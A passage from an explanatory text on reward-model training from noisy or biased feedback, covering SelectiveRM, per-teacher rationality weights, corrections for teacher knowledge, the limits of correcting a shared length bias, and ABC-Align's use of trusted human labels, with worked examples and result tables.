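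The method also cannot represent a bias towards long answers. Its features are the same whichever answer the teacher chose, so the estimated error rate can depend on the difference in length but not on whether the teacher chose the longer answer.

SelectiveRM, a method from Pan and colleagues, uses the idea that similar answers should get similar labels. It trains on answers labelled individually as good or bad. Matching a labelled answer to the model's prediction for an answer carries a penalty that rises with the difference in meaning between the two answers and with the mismatch between label and prediction. Optimal transport, a technique for finding the set of matches with the lowest total penalty, matches only a chosen share of the data. Labels left unmatched don't affect that training step.

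Suppose three nearly identical answers are labeled good, good and bad, and the model gives each an 80% chance of being good. The loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 for each "good" label and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 for the "bad" one. If the method keeps the two thirds of the data with the lowest loss, it drops the "bad" label.

Pan and colleagues reversed training labels in three datasets and measured the squared error on unaltered test labels.

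| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best of 15 other methods | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

Most of the gain came from dropping labels. A version that ignored the answers' meanings but still dropped the worst matches scored 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062. The best share of labels to keep was roughly one minus the error rate, so the developer still needs an estimate of that rate. Policies trained with the resulting reward model were also somewhat safer. On HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, a Qwen model's safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

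Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when errors look systematic. If teachers overrate every answer with a certain feature, the wrong labels match their neighbours and a correct label looks like the exception. The method can also discard an accurate judgement of an unusual answer.

### Errors that vary by teacher or kind of feedback

A developer can also give each teacher, or each kind of feedback, its own rationality β, so that the probability of choosing the better item is σ(β × gap). A higher β means less noise. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* uses a similar factor for each judge.

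If all the labels come from one source, assuming the wrong β changes only the scale of the rewards, not their order. With several sources, assuming the same β for all of them can distort one reward gap relative to another. Suppose a careful teacher has β = 2, a careless one has β = 0.5, and each judges a different pair with a true gap of 0.5. A model that assumes β = 1 for both learns gaps of 1.0 and 0.25. If we know β, we can also tell how informative each label is. For closely matched items, the information in a label grows with β², so one label from the careful teacher carries as much information as 16 from the careless one.

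The same idea applies when a developer combines comparisons with demonstrations or ratings. But the developer can estimate β only if the sources cover some of the same items, or items whose true rewards the developer knows. Otherwise, the developer can't tell a careless teacher who judges easy pairs from a careful one who judges hard pairs.

A high β means only that the learned reward predicts a teacher's choices well. If seven of ten teachers share a strong bias towards long answers, the learned reward will probably include that bias. The three unbiased teachers will then seem less rational, and the model will give their labels less weight.

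Modelling what teachers know can capture the direction of an error as well as its size. Suppose one answer is correct but plain, and another sounds confident but contains a factual error. Subject experts prefer the correct answer 80% of the time, and other teachers prefer it 40% of the time. On the logistic scale, these rates correspond to reward gaps of 1.39 and −0.41, so not knowing the facts lowers the gap by 1.79. When non-experts judge similar pairs, the developer could add 1.79 to the gap estimated from their judgements.

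The correction requires knowing who the experts are and assumes that the two groups differ only in their knowledge. It must also work on new pairs, where the error may be harder or easier to spot. Even exact knowledge of teachers' beliefs isn't always enough, as Lang and colleagues showed with their graphics-driver example.

### Why a shared bias needs outside information

An earlier section showed that teachers who overrate long answers by 0.3 points per 100 tokens give the same labels as unbiased teachers for whom length really is worth that much. A training method that uses only the labels must therefore give length the same bonus in both cases. Giving no bonus is wrong by 0.3 if the teachers are unbiased, and giving the full bonus is wrong by 0.3 if they are biased. A bonus of 0.15 is wrong by 0.15 either way, which is the smallest possible worst-case error. This holds for any loss, filter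 or amount of data. To do better, the developer needs information from elsewhere, such as a fact check, labels from people who don't share the bias, or a rule that length shouldn't count.

ABC-Align, the method of Frankel and colleagues, uses a small set of trusted human labels to correct a language model that labels everything. The language model also labels the examples that people have judged, and the difference between the two sets of labels provides an estimate of its bias. Removing that bias completely would make training depend heavily on a few human labels, whose random errors would then matter a lot. The method therefore removes only a share a of the bias. With unlimited labels from the language model, the best share is

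a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the size of the bias in the gradient and n is the number of human labels. S is the variance that one human label contributes, after subtracting whatever the language model's label on the same example can predict. The expected squared error of the gradient is then a × S/n.

In the earlier example with B = 0.2, the language model's labels alone left an error of about 0.04, as did 25 human labels alone. If S = 1, the best combination of the two sets a to 0.5 and has an error of 0.02. With 400 human labels, a rises to 0.94 and the error falls to 0.0024. In practice B and S are unknown, so the algorithm adjusts the mixture during training.

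Frankel and colleagues tested this on reward models, using human labels for 5% of the data and four models as teachers. The table shows accuracy on held-out human preferences. Pooling treats human and model labels as equally reliable, and full correction sets a to 1.

| Teacher's agreement with people | Human labels only | Pooling | Full correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
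| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best in every row, but its gain in the last row is puzzling because the teacher was a model with an untrained output layer. Its labels should carry little information about quality, yet adding them raised accuracy by five points. Part of the gain might come from weakening the influence of noisy human labels, which can reduce overfitting even if whatever replaces them is uninformative. The best result came from the teacher with 74% agreement, not the one with 82%, so agreement isn't the only thing that matters.

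The method measures bias relative to the trusted labels. If the people who provide them overlook the same confidently stated falsehoods as the language model, the estimated bias is zero and the error remains. The trusted examples also have to resemble the rest of the data, because a bias that appears only in medical answers won't show up in a trusted set about cooking.

A developer who knows where to look may need few trusted labels to detect a bias. In the earlier length example, biased teachers prefer the better answer 33% of the time, and unbiased ones would prefer it 55% of the time. About 38 trusted labels on pairs like that one would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If only one pair in a hundred has such a difference in length, a developer who picks pairs at random needs about 3,800 labels.
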